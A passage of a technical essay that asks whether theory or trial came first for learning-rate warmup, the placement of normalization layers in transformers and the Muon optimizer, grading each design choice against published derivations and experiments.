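| Start low and raise the rate | Selected, if curvature falls early in training | A rate that is safe at the start is then too small later |
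| Start low and raise the rate | Permitted, if curvature is constant | On a quadratic, the order of the rates doesn't matter |
| A straight line | Permitted | Loss-driven curves did as well, and the derivation of a line needs a gap that shrinks as 1/t |
| A start at zero or a hundredth of the peak | Permitted | A start at over a third of the peak also worked |
| The length | Selected once measured | It depends on curvature and the loss curve, or on constants fitted to short runs |
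| Fixed lengths, such as 4,000 steps | Permitted | No theory leads to these numbers |

The direction of warmup is therefore the easiest part to recover. A system with knowledge of numerical optimization could start with a low learning rate and measure whether the sharpness falls over the first few hundred steps. If it does, the case for raising the learning rate takes one line of algebra. The system would have to find the length of the warmup from short training runs, as Topollai and Choromanska did.

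### Growing the network during warmup

Theory about sharpness has also led to a new heuristic. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) starts from Adam's stability limit. When β₁ is 0.9, the limit on the preconditioned sharpness is about 38/α, where α is the learning rate. The limit is 380,000 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 38,000 at 0.001. Raising the learning rate early in training therefore leaves less room for curvature.

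They made it practical to track this curvature in models with billions of parameters. Their method reuses the sharpest direction from the previous step as a first guess for the next one, so each step needs fewer than five Hessian-vector products (which measure curvature along one direction without building the whole Hessian). They found that the curvature spiked mostly during learning-rate warmup and that deeper networks had more curvature.

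Ramasinghe and colleagues' remedy, architecture warmup, keeps the network shallow while the learning rate rises. Some transformer layers begin as identity functions, which pass their input through unchanged, and the training code gradually activates them after the learning rate peaks. They report fewer instabilities and a wider range of usable learning rates, without slower convergence.

The stability limit gives the direction of this rule, which is to add depth when the learning rate falls, but it doesn't determine how many layers to hold back or how quickly to activate them. Even the link between depth and curvature rests partly on measurement. Ramasinghe and colleagues prove only that an upper bound on the curvature rises with depth, and they point out that the curvature itself may stay well below that bound.

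## Applying the tests to where normalization is placed

The first transformers had their normalization layers after each residual addition, and most large language models now have them before each sublayer. Theorists can explain the change, but a convincing explanation may still be wrong, as the original explanation for batch normalization was.

### Batch normalization and its mistaken reason

Batch normalization takes each signal in a layer, subtracts its mean over the minibatch and divides by its standard deviation. Its inventors proposed it to reduce internal covariate shift, the drift in a layer's inputs during training.

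In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this by putting the shift back. They trained the image network VGG on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each batch normalization layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. When they added the same noise to the network without normalization, it didn't train.

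They also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when they updated the layers before it. If batch normalization reduces the shift, this change should be smaller in networks that use it, but it was about the same or larger.

They argued instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. When they moved along the direction of the gradient, the gradient changed far less with batch normalization, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. That makes larger learning rates safe. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a batch normalization layer makes the loss smoother.

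*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against covariate shift but offers a rival explanation, that batch normalization helps by letting the optimizer adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. Santurkar and colleagues also tried three other ways of normalizing, which smoothed the loss about as much and trained about as well. Smoothness is therefore a reason to normalize, but not a reason to choose batch normalization over these alternatives. Cohen and colleagues' later work on the edge of stability complicates the smoothness explanation, because curvature measured during training depends on the learning rate as well as the architecture.

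The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the covariate shift idea "seems not to be a valid explanation" but is no worse than thousands of other vague claims in the field. Practitioners kept using batch normalization after its original explanation had failed.

### Two places for layer normalization

Transformers use layer normalization, which works on the vector v for a single token instead of a whole minibatch:

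LN(v) = γ(v − μ)/s + b.

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of v, and γ and b are trainable. A common variant, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean.

A transformer layer has two sublayers. Attention mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. Each sublayer F has a residual connection, which adds the sublayer's input x to its output, giving x + F(x). The signal can therefore take the branch through F or skip it. The running total passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream.

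Post-norm normalizes the stream after each addition:

xₗ₊₁ = LN(xₗ + F(xₗ)).

Pre-norm normalizes only the input to the branch:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ)).

Because pre-norm leaves the stream itself alone, designers add one more normalization layer just before the network makes its prediction.

### Dating the move to pre-norm

Vaswani's group used post-norm in the original 2017 transformer. By 2018, pre-norm was available in Tensor2Tensor, a code library by several members of that group, and in OpenNMT, a translation library. Papers by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli in 2018 and by two other groups in 2019 also used pre-norm. One of those groups, led by Qiang Wang, trained 30-layer encoders and found that pre-norm's advantage appeared as networks got deeper.

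In *Transformers without Tears* (2019), Toan Nguyen and Julian Salazar already noted that many translation frameworks had recently adopted pre-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues made the best-known theoretical case for it the following year, in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. They cite these earlier systems and papers, so their theory clearly didn't introduce the heuristic.

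### The argument from gradients at initialization

Xiong and colleagues ask how large the gradients are before the first training step. They simplify the transformer by using square weight matrices, Gaussian inputs, and attention that initially weights all tokens equally.

After normalization, a token's vector with d entries has squared length d. The feedforward network's ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which halves the expected squared length. The network's output points in a direction unrelated to the stream, so adding it increases the stream's expected squared length by d/2.

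Under post-norm, the vector entering the last normalization therefore has squared length d + d/2 = 1.5d, no matter how many layers came before. Under pre-norm, nothing resets the stream, so the additions accumulate. Each layer adds d/2 from the feedforward network and between 0 and d from attention, so after L layers the squared length is between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d.

On the way back, a normalization layer multiplies the gradient by roughly √d divided by the length of its input. A longer input means a smaller gradient. For 12 layers, the calculation gives:

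| | Squared length entering the last normalization | Gradient divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 1.5d | 1.2 |
| Pre-norm | 7d to 19d | 2.6 to 4.4 |

The last feedforward layer's gradient is thus about 2.2 to 3.6 times smaller under pre-norm. Xiong and colleagues' theorem bounds this gradient by a multiple of d√(ln d) for post-norm and d√(ln d / L) for pre-norm, where L is the number of layers. The pre-norm bound is smaller by a factor of √L, which is about 3.5 for 12 layers and 6.9 for 48.

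Both results are upper limits on the gradient, and a constant limit doesn't prove that the gradient itself is constant. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured the gradients in real translation models with 6 to 14 layers in each half. The post-norm gradient stayed near 1.6 at every depth, while the pre-norm gradient fell.

### From large gradients to warmup

Xiong and colleagues argue that post-norm needs warmup because large gradients near the output make a high initial learning rate dangerous. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model trained with Adam scored about 34 on BLEU, a 100-point scale, with 4,000 steps of warmup and 8.45 without it. A pre-norm model reached about 34 with no warmup, and its ninth checkpoint was nearly as good as the post-norm model's fifteenth.

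This prediction has some use-novelty, because earlier users of pre-norm had kept warmup and the theory gave a reason to try removing it. *Transformers without Tears* independently reported that pre-norm models can train without warmup.

But Adam's first step has size α regardless of the gradient's size, so the large gradients in the theorem can't by themselves explain why the post-norm model failed with Adam. Xiong and colleagues also found that post-norm needed warmup with SGD, where their argument applies directly. They call gradient size only one of the reasons.

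Changing the initial weights can also help, without moving the normalization layers. *Transformers without Tears* recovered part of post-norm's stability by using smaller initial weights. *GradInit* (2021) trained the original post-norm transformer without warmup by choosing the initial weights well.

Recent pre-norm language models are still usually trained with warmup, for reasons beyond the size of the last layer's gradient.

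### Which placement ends up better

The theorem covers only the start of training. It doesn't show which placement produces the better final model, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Nguyen and Salazar found that pre-norm could improve translation models for languages with little training data but made a standard English–German model worse. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm usually does better than pre-norm if training converges.

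That advantage has not carried over to some larger language models. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. The table shows training perplexity, where lower is better. HybridNorm mixes pre-norm and post-norm within each layer. Peri-LN and SiameseNorm are explained below.

| Placement | Rate 0.0004 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.002 |
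|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 12.61 | diverged | not reported |
| Pre-norm | 11.21 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| Peri-LN | 11.25 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| HybridNorm | 10.91 | diverged | diverged |
| SiameseNorm | 10.57 | 10.43 | 10.48 |

At the low learning rate, 0.0004, post-norm trained successfully but did worse than pre-norm. HybridNorm did better than pre-norm at that rate but failed at the higher ones. Someone who compared the two only at 0.0004 would choose HybridNorm, but pre-norm's best result, 10.84 at a higher rate, is slightly better than HybridNorm's 10.91. Pre-norm's stability therefore improves the final model indirectly, by allowing a higher learning rate.

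### Growing hidden states and Peri-LN

The additions that accumulate in pre-norm shrink the gradient at the start of training, but they cause a problem later. In the calculation for initial weights, the length of the stream grows as the square root of depth, but Li and colleagues found nearly exponential growth in trained models. A late layer then has to produce a very large output to change the stream much.

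*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal. It treats the layers as moments in time and each branch's output as a push on the stream. Under pre-norm, the training loss doesn't penalize the size of a push, so some optimal solutions have arbitrarily large ones. Weight decay adds a penalty, but the theorem still only limits the average size of the final entries to a multiple of (1 + C)ᴰ, where D is the number of layers and C depends on the strength of the decay.

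Peri-LN normalizes the branch's output as well as its input:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + LN(F(LN(xₗ))).

The trainable γ and b now set the size of each addition, so the limit grows in proportion to depth. If C is 0.1, the pre-norm limit allows growth by a factor of 97 over 48 layers and about 9,400 over 96. With γ equal to 1 and b equal to 0, the Peri-LN limit allows an increase of 96 over 48 layers and 192 over 96.

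The pre-norm result allows exponential growth but doesn't show that training causes it. The Peri-LN result is more useful because it rules out exponential growth as long as γ and b stay bounded.

Practice came first here too. CogView, an image generator, used this kind of double normalization in 2021, and Google's language models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 used it later. Kan and colleagues say the developers' documentation barely explains the choice. *Peri-LN* (2025) gave the placement its current name. According to Kan and colleagues, that paper reported better performance than pre-norm but relied mostly on experiments. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the two placements performed about equally well.

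Controlling the size of the stream doesn't guarantee a better model. Li and colleagues added a normalization layer right after the embedding in a pre-norm model. This made the stream's size more even across the early layers, but perplexity got worse by 0.4.

### Why late pre-norm layers do little

In *Transforming Rank* (July 2026), Everett proposed that the number of gradient directions preserved through the network matters, as well as the gradient's size. She measures this number with the effective rank. If four directions pass through equally well, the effective rank is 4. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1, and the network responds to only one kind of change in its input.

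The matrix multiplications and ReLUs in a branch reduce the effective rank, while the skip connection passes every direction through unchanged. The outcome depends on the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the amount of gradient flowing through the branch relative to the amount flowing through the skip connection.

Under post-norm, each normalization resets the stream to the same size, so the ratio of a branch's output size to the stream's size is the same in every layer, and every layer reduces the rank further. Under pre-norm, the stream grows as the square root of depth at initialization, but each branch's output stays the same size. The ratio in the hundredth block is therefore about a tenth of the ratio in the first, and the rank levels off.

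Two experiments by Everett ruled out layer normalization itself as the cause of the gradient's lost directions. A network with no normalization lost rank just as fast as one with post-norm. When she kept the rescaling but removed the part of its gradient that deletes a direction, the rank collapsed exactly as before.

She then trained networks of many depths and initial weight sizes on CIFAR-10. The pre-norm networks all kept an effective rank above 20% of their width, and all of them trained. Post-norm networks whose rank had fallen to 1–2% of their width did little better than guessing. This is a coarse test, as Everett acknowledges, because CIFAR-10 is easy. Depth and initial weight size affect more than rank, so the experiment doesn't show that lost rank caused the failures. Most of her analysis also leaves out attention.

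Her account ties pre-norm's main strength to its main weakness. A late layer that barely changes the stream loses little rank, but it also contributes little computation. This fits the finding that removing individual late layers from trained pre-norm language models barely reduces performance.

It also shows that the theory doesn't single out pre-norm. Multiplying each branch's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, keeps the initial rank the same at every depth with either placement. Many developers of large models leave the branches unscaled anyway.

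### Adding layers during training

Xiong and colleagues' theorem assumes that every layer is present from the start. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, tested what happens when this isn't true. In experiments published in August 2026, they trained nine-layer models to imitate Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model. Some models had all nine layers throughout. Others started with three layers and gained three more at a time. The validation losses were:

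| | All layers from the start | Layers added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.7603 | 2.7658 |
| Post-norm | 2.7607 | 2.7330 |

With all layers present, the placements tied. When depth grew in stages, post-norm won by 0.0328.

The staged models went through the same data three times, so extra training might explain the result. Ren and colleagues therefore trained the full-depth post-norm model with as much computation in its layers as the staged model used. Its loss fell to 2.7518, closing about a third of the gap. With even more training it reached 2.7428, still higher than the staged model's 2.7330.

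They think the cause is the stream that a new block receives from the blocks below it. This stream is normalized in post-norm, but its size is uncontrolled in pre-norm. Removing the last three layers raised the loss by only 0.02 in the staged pre-norm model, compared with 2.34 in the pre-norm model that had all its layers from the start, so the new layers in the staged model had learned to do almost nothing.

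These results come from one random seed, a small model and a single low learning rate, which suits post-norm. The gap was almost the same, 0.0332, when Ren and colleagues froze the older layers, so it probably isn't due to chance. They didn't change the size of the stream directly to see whether the gap would close, so their explanation is still a conjecture.

### SiameseNorm and KiteNorm

Two other groups designed new placements in 2026 with these theories in mind. Li and colleagues claim that a single stream struggles to keep an open path for gradients while also keeping its size under control. SiameseNorm has two streams, X and Y, which share the same branch:

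O = F(X + LN(Y)), then X ← LN(X + O) and Y ← Y + O.

X behaves like post-norm and Y like pre-norm. SiameseNorm beat pre-norm at every learning rate tested. It also beat pre-norm on a 15-billion-parameter model, lowering perplexity from 7.92 to 7.76 while slowing training by only 0.5%.

Some of the gain comes from two additions: normalizing the combined input to the branch and scaling down the updates to X in deeper layers. With neither addition, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 10.88, slightly worse than pre-norm's 10.84. Normalizing the input, which pre-norm also does, brought it to 10.68, and the scaling brought it to 10.43.

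In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) keep a single stream and try to repair post-norm. They prove that a normalization layer can multiply the gradient by at most the largest entry of γ divided by s, the standard deviation of the layer's input. If s is 2 and γ is 1, each layer at least halves any gradient that flows only through skip connections, and after 24 such layers less than a ten-millionth of it is left. KiteNorm therefore adds a penalty to the loss when the variance rises above 1. It also normalizes the branch's input and multiplies its output by 1/(2L), where L is the number of layers.

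In 48-layer models, KiteNorm reached a perplexity of 19.08, compared with 20.24 for pre-norm, 21.37 for Peri-LN and 24.81 for plain post-norm, each at its best learning rate. It also beat pre-norm at 1.3 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 14.93 compared with 15.46. If these results hold up, Li and colleagues' case for two streams is weaker than it looks.

The theory behind KiteNorm supports weakening the branches but doesn't determine by how much. A 48-layer model has 96 sublayers, so KiteNorm multiplies each branch's output by about 0.01. Everett's rule for keeping the initial rank steady would give about 0.1. Trochelmann and colleagues took the strength of their scaling from an earlier method and say they don't have a complete theory. Neither SiameseNorm nor KiteNorm has yet been through an independent comparison at the scale of the largest models.

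### Whether any theory came first

Kan and colleagues write that the position of layer normalization "has evolved largely through empirical testing and heuristics", and the dates support this. Pre-norm was in use about two years before Xiong and colleagues' proof, and double normalization was in use about four years before Kan and colleagues' theorem.

The best candidate for an earlier theory is an argument that Everett traces to Kaiming He and colleagues in 2016. If every layer multiplies the skip path by a number λ, L layers multiply it by λᴸ, which vanishes or explodes unless λ is 1. Post-norm rescales the skip path. In Xiong and colleagues' simplified transformer, each normalization after a feedforward network divides it by √1.5, so after 12 of them a signal that stays on the skip path shrinks to 9% of its original size. Somebody could have worked this out in 2017 and chosen pre-norm.

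However, the argument isn't decisive. In the same simplified network, the feedforward branches on average add back exactly as much gradient as the skip path loses there. To see what is wrong with post-norm, you also have to know that the branches lose rank, or that attention and training disturb this balance. The transformer's designers chose post-norm despite the 2016 argument, and the model worked well at the depths they used.

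| Decision | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization over other kinds | Permitted | Other kinds smooth the loss as much |
| Pre-norm over post-norm for a stable start | Selected, if the network is deep and has full-strength branches and ordinary initial weights | Pre-norm's gradients shrink with depth and its rank levels off |
| Pre-norm over post-norm for a stable start | Permitted, if designers may change the branches or initial weights | Weaker branches and better initial weights also help |
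| Pre-norm for the best final model | Does not apply | The calculation uses the initial weights, which training changes |
| Peri-LN over pre-norm | Permitted | It limits the growth of the stream, but comparisons disagree about whether the model improves |

Xiong and colleagues' calculation uses only Gaussian statistics and the chain rule, so a system with no machine-learning knowledge could repeat it for any placement it was given. The system could then rank the placements by how safely training starts, but it would have to train models to find out which one ends with the lowest loss.

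## Applying the tests to Muon, whose origin is disputed

For AdamW, warmup and pre-norm, the dates show that practice came before theory. Muon is harder to place because its theory and its first successful trials appeared within weeks of each other, from people who were in contact. Two descriptions of it are each partly right. Schmidt lists it among the methods that changed practice without a proof, while *Phases of MUON* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) traces its original motivation to the theory of steepest descent under the spectral norm.

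### What Muon does to a weight matrix

Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, but SGD and Adam treat a matrix as a plain list of numbers. Muon makes use of the matrix structure. It arranges the gradient as a matrix G and keeps a moving average,

Mₖ = βMₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₖ.

The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits M into perpendicular input directions (the columns of V), matching output directions (the columns of U), and a strength for each pair. These strengths are the singular values, on the diagonal of Σ. Muon replaces them all with 1:

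Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ − αUVᵀ.

UVᵀ is the semi-orthogonal matrix nearest to M, meaning the nearest one whose rows or columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

For example, a 2-by-2 average with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has singular values of 10, along the direction (1, 1), and 0.1, along (1, −1). The table compares three updates before they are multiplied by the learning rate. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the entries.

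| Method | Rows of the update | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | (5.05, 4.95), (4.95, 5.05) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Signs only | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD barely moves along the weak direction, taking signs erases it, and Muon gives it the same weight as the strong one. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, inspected the updates that Adam and SGD with momentum produce in transformers and found that a few directions dominated them. He speculates that the weak directions matter for learning. They could also be mostly noise, in which case Muon amplifies that noise.

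Computing the decomposition at every step is slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats

X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times. Each repetition turns every singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves U and V alone. In the example, the singular values start at almost 1 and 0.01. With Jordan's coefficients (3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315), both end up near 0.70. The textbook polynomial of the same degree, (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, raises 0.01 only to 0.23 in five steps, although it would eventually converge to exactly 1.

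### Who knew what, and when

The central step is much older than Muon. In 2015, David Carlson and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of generative network, by orthogonalizing the gradient. They had derived the method by minimizing an upper bound on the loss. They used a full singular value decomposition and no momentum.

Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018, reached a similar update by another route. They extended AdaGrad to matrices by keeping two running sums, of GGᵀ and GᵀG, and multiplying the gradient on each side by the inverse fourth root of one sum. If you drop the sums and use only the current gradient, the update is

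(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ,

which is Muon without momentum.

In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized the gradient and then applied momentum to the result. According to Jordan, their best setup performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum. Jordan found that applying momentum before orthogonalizing works better.

In September 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse's *Old Optimizer, New Norm* pointed out the link between Shampoo and UVᵀ and derived the update as steepest descent under the spectral norm. An appendix suggests computing the update by Newton–Schulz iteration and tuning the coefficients graphically. Jordan posted Muon's definition on 4 October. On 15 October, Muon replaced AdamW in the record run of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible.

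In his write-up from later in 2024, Jordan credits the theorists. He says that Bernstein and Newhouse sent him their paper, and that Bernstein had been posting about a closely related algorithm for several months before Muon. Bernstein and Newhouse also thank Jordan for helpful conversations. So it would be wrong to say that the spectral-norm account came after Muon, although Bernstein's post "Deriving Muon" did.

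But Jordan doesn't present Muon as a deduction either. He writes that one valid answer to why orthogonalizing helps is "It just is OK?", then offers the theory and his observation about weak directions as two possible motivations. For evidence he relies on the contest, where rivals have every reason to tune AdamW well and take the record back. He settled several other choices by trial:

- Nesterov's version of momentum, which looks slightly ahead along the current direction, did a bit better in every case he tested.
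- In attention, Muon works better on three of the weight matrices separately than on one combined matrix.
- The embedding and output layers do better with AdamW.

Jordan notes that theory predicts different treatment for the embedding layer but not for the output layer.

He also seems to have reached the method without knowing about Carlson's work, since he didn't add a subsection on it until July 2025. The documents don't show whether he would have tried orthogonalization without the paper that Bernstein and Newhouse sent him.

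### Whether the theory selects the spectral norm

Steepest descent starts from the same kind of expression as the descent lemma. You choose the change in the weights, ΔW, that minimizes

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (L/2)‖ΔW‖²,

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The answer depends on how you measure the size of ΔW. If you use the square root of the sum of squared entries, you get gradient descent. If you use the largest entry, you get an update made of signs, as in Adam without its averages. If you use the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, you get a multiple of UVᵀ.

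The framework by itself can therefore justify more than one optimizer. If a sign-based optimizer had won the speedrun, the same paper would have contained its derivation too. Bernstein and Newhouse admit that the norms behind existing optimizers look "somewhat arbitrary".

They do give a reason to prefer the spectral norm. Take a linear model with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, a squared loss, and inputs of length √d_in. An update changes the output by ΔWx, and the length of ΔWx is at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of x. This gives

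f(W + ΔW) ≤ f(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½(d_in/d_out)‖ΔW‖²,

with the spectral norm on the right. Minimizing this bound produces UVᵀ.

The bound covers the worst case, in which every input points in the direction that ΔW stretches most. If the inputs are instead spread evenly over all directions, the last term is exactly the sum of squared entries of ΔW divided by 2d_out, and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of d_out reaches the minimum in one step. Muon generally can't, because it moves equally far in every direction. The theory therefore leads to the spectral norm if you know only how long the inputs are, but not if you also know how they are spread.

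The bound doesn't produce exactly Muon, either. Its solution multiplies UVᵀ by the sum of the singular values, so the steps shrink along with the gradient, whereas Muon's don't. *Deriving Muon*, a reader's notes on Bernstein's later post, gives a derivation without this mismatch. It limits how much an update may change a layer's outputs and finds the update that lowers the loss fastest within that limit. The resulting step has a fixed size.

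This version also determines how the step should depend on a layer's shape. For a layer with A outputs and B inputs, PyTorch's documentation gives Bernstein's factor as √(A/B), Jordan's as a similar one that never falls below 1, and Moonshot AI's as 0.2√max(A, B).

| Outputs × inputs | Bernstein | Jordan | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 4,096 × 1,024 | 2 | 2 | 12.8 |
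| 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.5 | 1 | 12.8 |

The overall scale doesn't matter much, because you can absorb it into the learning rate. But Bernstein's scaling gives the layer in the last row half the step of the square layer, Jordan's gives it the same step, and Moonshot's gives it twice the step. Bernstein's scaling follows from the derivation, but PyTorch uses Jordan's by default.

Moonshot chose its factor to match the size of AdamW's updates, so that developers could reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. The entries of UVᵀ typically have size 1/√max(A, B), so the factor brings them to 0.2, close to the 0.23 that Adam's formulas give when noise dominates.

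### Tests with other singular values

If the spectral norm explains Muon's success, replacing its equal singular values with unequal ones should worsen performance. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) tests a family of updates that raise each singular value to a power p, where p = 1 gives ordinary momentum and p = 0 gives Muon. In the 2-by-2 example, p = ½ turns 10 and 0.1 into about 3.2 and 0.32, which reduces the ratio between them from 100 to 10. In its experiments, which tuned learning rates separately for matrices and vectors and used no weight decay, p = 0 was crucial for stability when the update was a plain momentum average.

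*What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) also finds that equalizing the singular values helps consistently, but argues that this is "not the full picture". Adapting the step to the variance of the gradients, as Adam does, improved methods like Muon further. According to a web page on the same work, Muon follows the spectral-norm direction more accurately than the other optimizers compared, but this accuracy doesn't fully explain how well each one performs.

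The biggest challenge comes from *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026), which reports that random or even inverted singular values work just as well. Inverted values would give the weak direction in the example more weight than the strong one, which nobody minimizing the bound would choose. In a simplified random model, the paper attributes Muon's success to its guarantee of a good step size, not to any ideal geometry.

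These results can be compatible. Compressing the singular values may help mainly because it prevents one direction from determining the step size, and several other sets of singular values may do the same. If so, Bernstein and Newhouse derived a good update from a premise that explains little of why it works.

### Hand-tuned and derived coefficients

The Newton–Schulz coefficients allow a cleaner comparison, because two groups solved nearly the same problem, one by search and the other by theory.

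Jordan wanted the coefficient *a* to be as large as possible, since it controls how fast small singular values grow. He had found that final singular values from 0.7 to 1.3 didn't harm training, so he accepted any polynomial that brought them into that range. He found his three coefficients with an ad hoc gradient-based search.

In *The Polar Express*, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) treated the choice of polynomials as a problem in approximation theory. They assumed that the singular values lie between some small number ℓ and 1, and looked for the sequence of polynomials that minimizes the values' worst-case distance from 1. If you can only multiply the values by a constant, and they lie between μ and L, the best constant is the familiar 2/(L + μ).

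Amsel and colleagues prove that a greedy method is optimal. You find the best polynomial for the current interval, work out where it sends the interval, and repeat. When ℓ is tiny, the ideal first polynomial multiplies the smallest singular values by about 8.5, compared with 3.4 for Jordan's. It can be this steep because it is applied only once. It also sends a singular value of 0.82 almost to zero, but the later polynomials correct this. Jordan applies the same polynomial every time, so his has to leave values near 1 roughly where they are. In practice, Amsel and colleagues use slightly gentler polynomials in the early steps to limit rounding errors.

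They then trained GPT-2 models with Muon, changing only the polynomials and tuning the learning rate for each version. The validation losses were:

| Model and training data | Jordan's coefficients | Polar Express | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 3.639 | 3.588 | 0.051 |
| 774 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 3.398 | 3.340 | 0.058 |
| 774 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2.921 | 2.913 | 0.008 |

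In the main 1-billion-token experiments, the training loss improved by almost the same amounts. A second heuristic search, by Jiacheng You, used six different polynomials. It improved the smaller model's loss only to 3.629 and barely changed the larger model's loss at 1 billion tokens.

So the derived coefficients did better, but only slightly on the longer run. The loss was worse with two or three steps of Polar Express than with five or six, but computing UVᵀ exactly was no better than using six. Reducing the error that the theory minimizes therefore stops helping once the error is small enough. The theory also doesn't determine ℓ. Amsel and colleagues guessed 0.001, though they say that being wrong by a factor of ten only adds a few steps.

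Most of the mathematics was available before Muon. Zdislav Kovarik had published the basic iteration by 1970, and in 2014 Jie Chen and Edmond Chow described a version that adapts the polynomial at each step. Bernstein and Newhouse derived their iteration from a formula in a textbook on matrix functions and learned only later that it was a classical method, which is unusually direct evidence that a reader of numerical analysis can derive it from the existing literature.

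However, numerical analysts had been solving a slightly different problem. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about faster implementations, notes that most of their research aimed for high accuracy, targeted ordinary processors or assumed square matrices. A system without machine-learning knowledge would need a few training runs to learn that a rough answer is good enough.

The speedrun has since adopted Polar Express, so the contest that made Muon famous now uses derived coefficients.

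### When Muon should beat methods based on signs

Paquette and colleagues compare Muon with signSGD, which is Adam with both betas set to zero. They use a problem simple enough to solve, in which the optimizer learns an N × N matrix from random examples by least squares.

Their first prediction concerns the batch size B. Momentum combines several minibatches, so the effective batch size is B(1 + β)/(1 − β). Muon gives its full benefit only when this is about N or more. With β = 0.9 and N = 1,024, that requires a batch of at least about 54 examples. In a smaller batch, the gradient doesn't contain enough information about the weaker directions.

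The second prediction is that Muon converges at most a constant factor faster than signSGD when the data vary equally in all directions. This fits the earlier case of evenly spread inputs, where Muon's geometry has nothing to correct. When some directions vary much more than others, large-batch Muon behaves as if the ratio between their variances were reduced to its square root, so variances 10,000 times apart act as if they were only 100 times apart.

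How much this helps depends on how quickly the variances fall from the strongest direction to the weakest. If they fall faster than the inverse square of their rank, and the target depends enough on the weaker directions, Muon should do better than signSGD. If they fall more slowly than the inverse of their rank, signSGD should do better. In between, which one does better can depend on how low a loss you want.

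The theory's error was below 2% in simulations with equally varying data, and the theory also predicted the loss curves for uneven data. But these simulations use the same least-squares model as the theory, so they check the mathematics and not whether a transformer meets the theory's conditions for Muon to win. Jordan's nearly low-rank updates suggest that it might, but he reported them in 2024, and they aren't a measurement of the variances. A proper test would estimate the variances in each layer of a language model, predict which optimizer will win, and then train with both.

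One formula does match practice. For large batches, Muon's best learning rate should exceed signSGD's by a factor proportional to √N. Moonshot's rule already had this square root, so the theory explains it after the fact.

The theory also predicts that a few Newton–Schulz steps will beat the exact UVᵀ at small batch sizes, because they leave the weakest directions partly suppressed. Amsel and colleagues found the two equally good, but that doesn't test this prediction. They trained a model of width 768 on batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and those batches are large if every token counts as an example.

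Another theorem gives Muon no advantage over Adam or ordinary momentum. *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (Beretti, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that near a minimum, all three have the same best convergence rate, which is the rate the heavy-ball method reaches on a quadratic.

Muon matches momentum there because programmers add a small constant, like Adam's ε, when they divide M by its size. Once M is much smaller than that constant, the division no longer normalizes it, and Muon becomes momentum with a different learning rate. In Jordan's code the constant is 10⁻⁷, so M is unlikely to get that small in a training run with minibatch noise. Without the constant, Muon at a fixed learning rate generally doesn't converge, because its steps never shrink.

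Other proofs justify the method as practitioners already use it. *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* shows that the approximate method converges as fast as the exact one, up to a constant factor that approaches 1 very quickly as you add steps. That limit doesn't apply to Jordan's polynomial, because its error stays near 0.3 however many steps you add. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* extends the analysis of Lion to show that Muon with decoupled weight decay limits the spectral norm of the weights. The analysis also covers many other algorithms, so it doesn't explain why one would choose Muon over the others.

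### What a derivation adds to a contest

| Part of Muon | How people found it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Equal singular values | Derived by 2015, successful in the speedrun in 2024 | Selected, if you know only the inputs' lengths |
| Averaging before orthogonalizing | Trial | Permitted |
| Jordan's three coefficients | Numerical search | Permitted |
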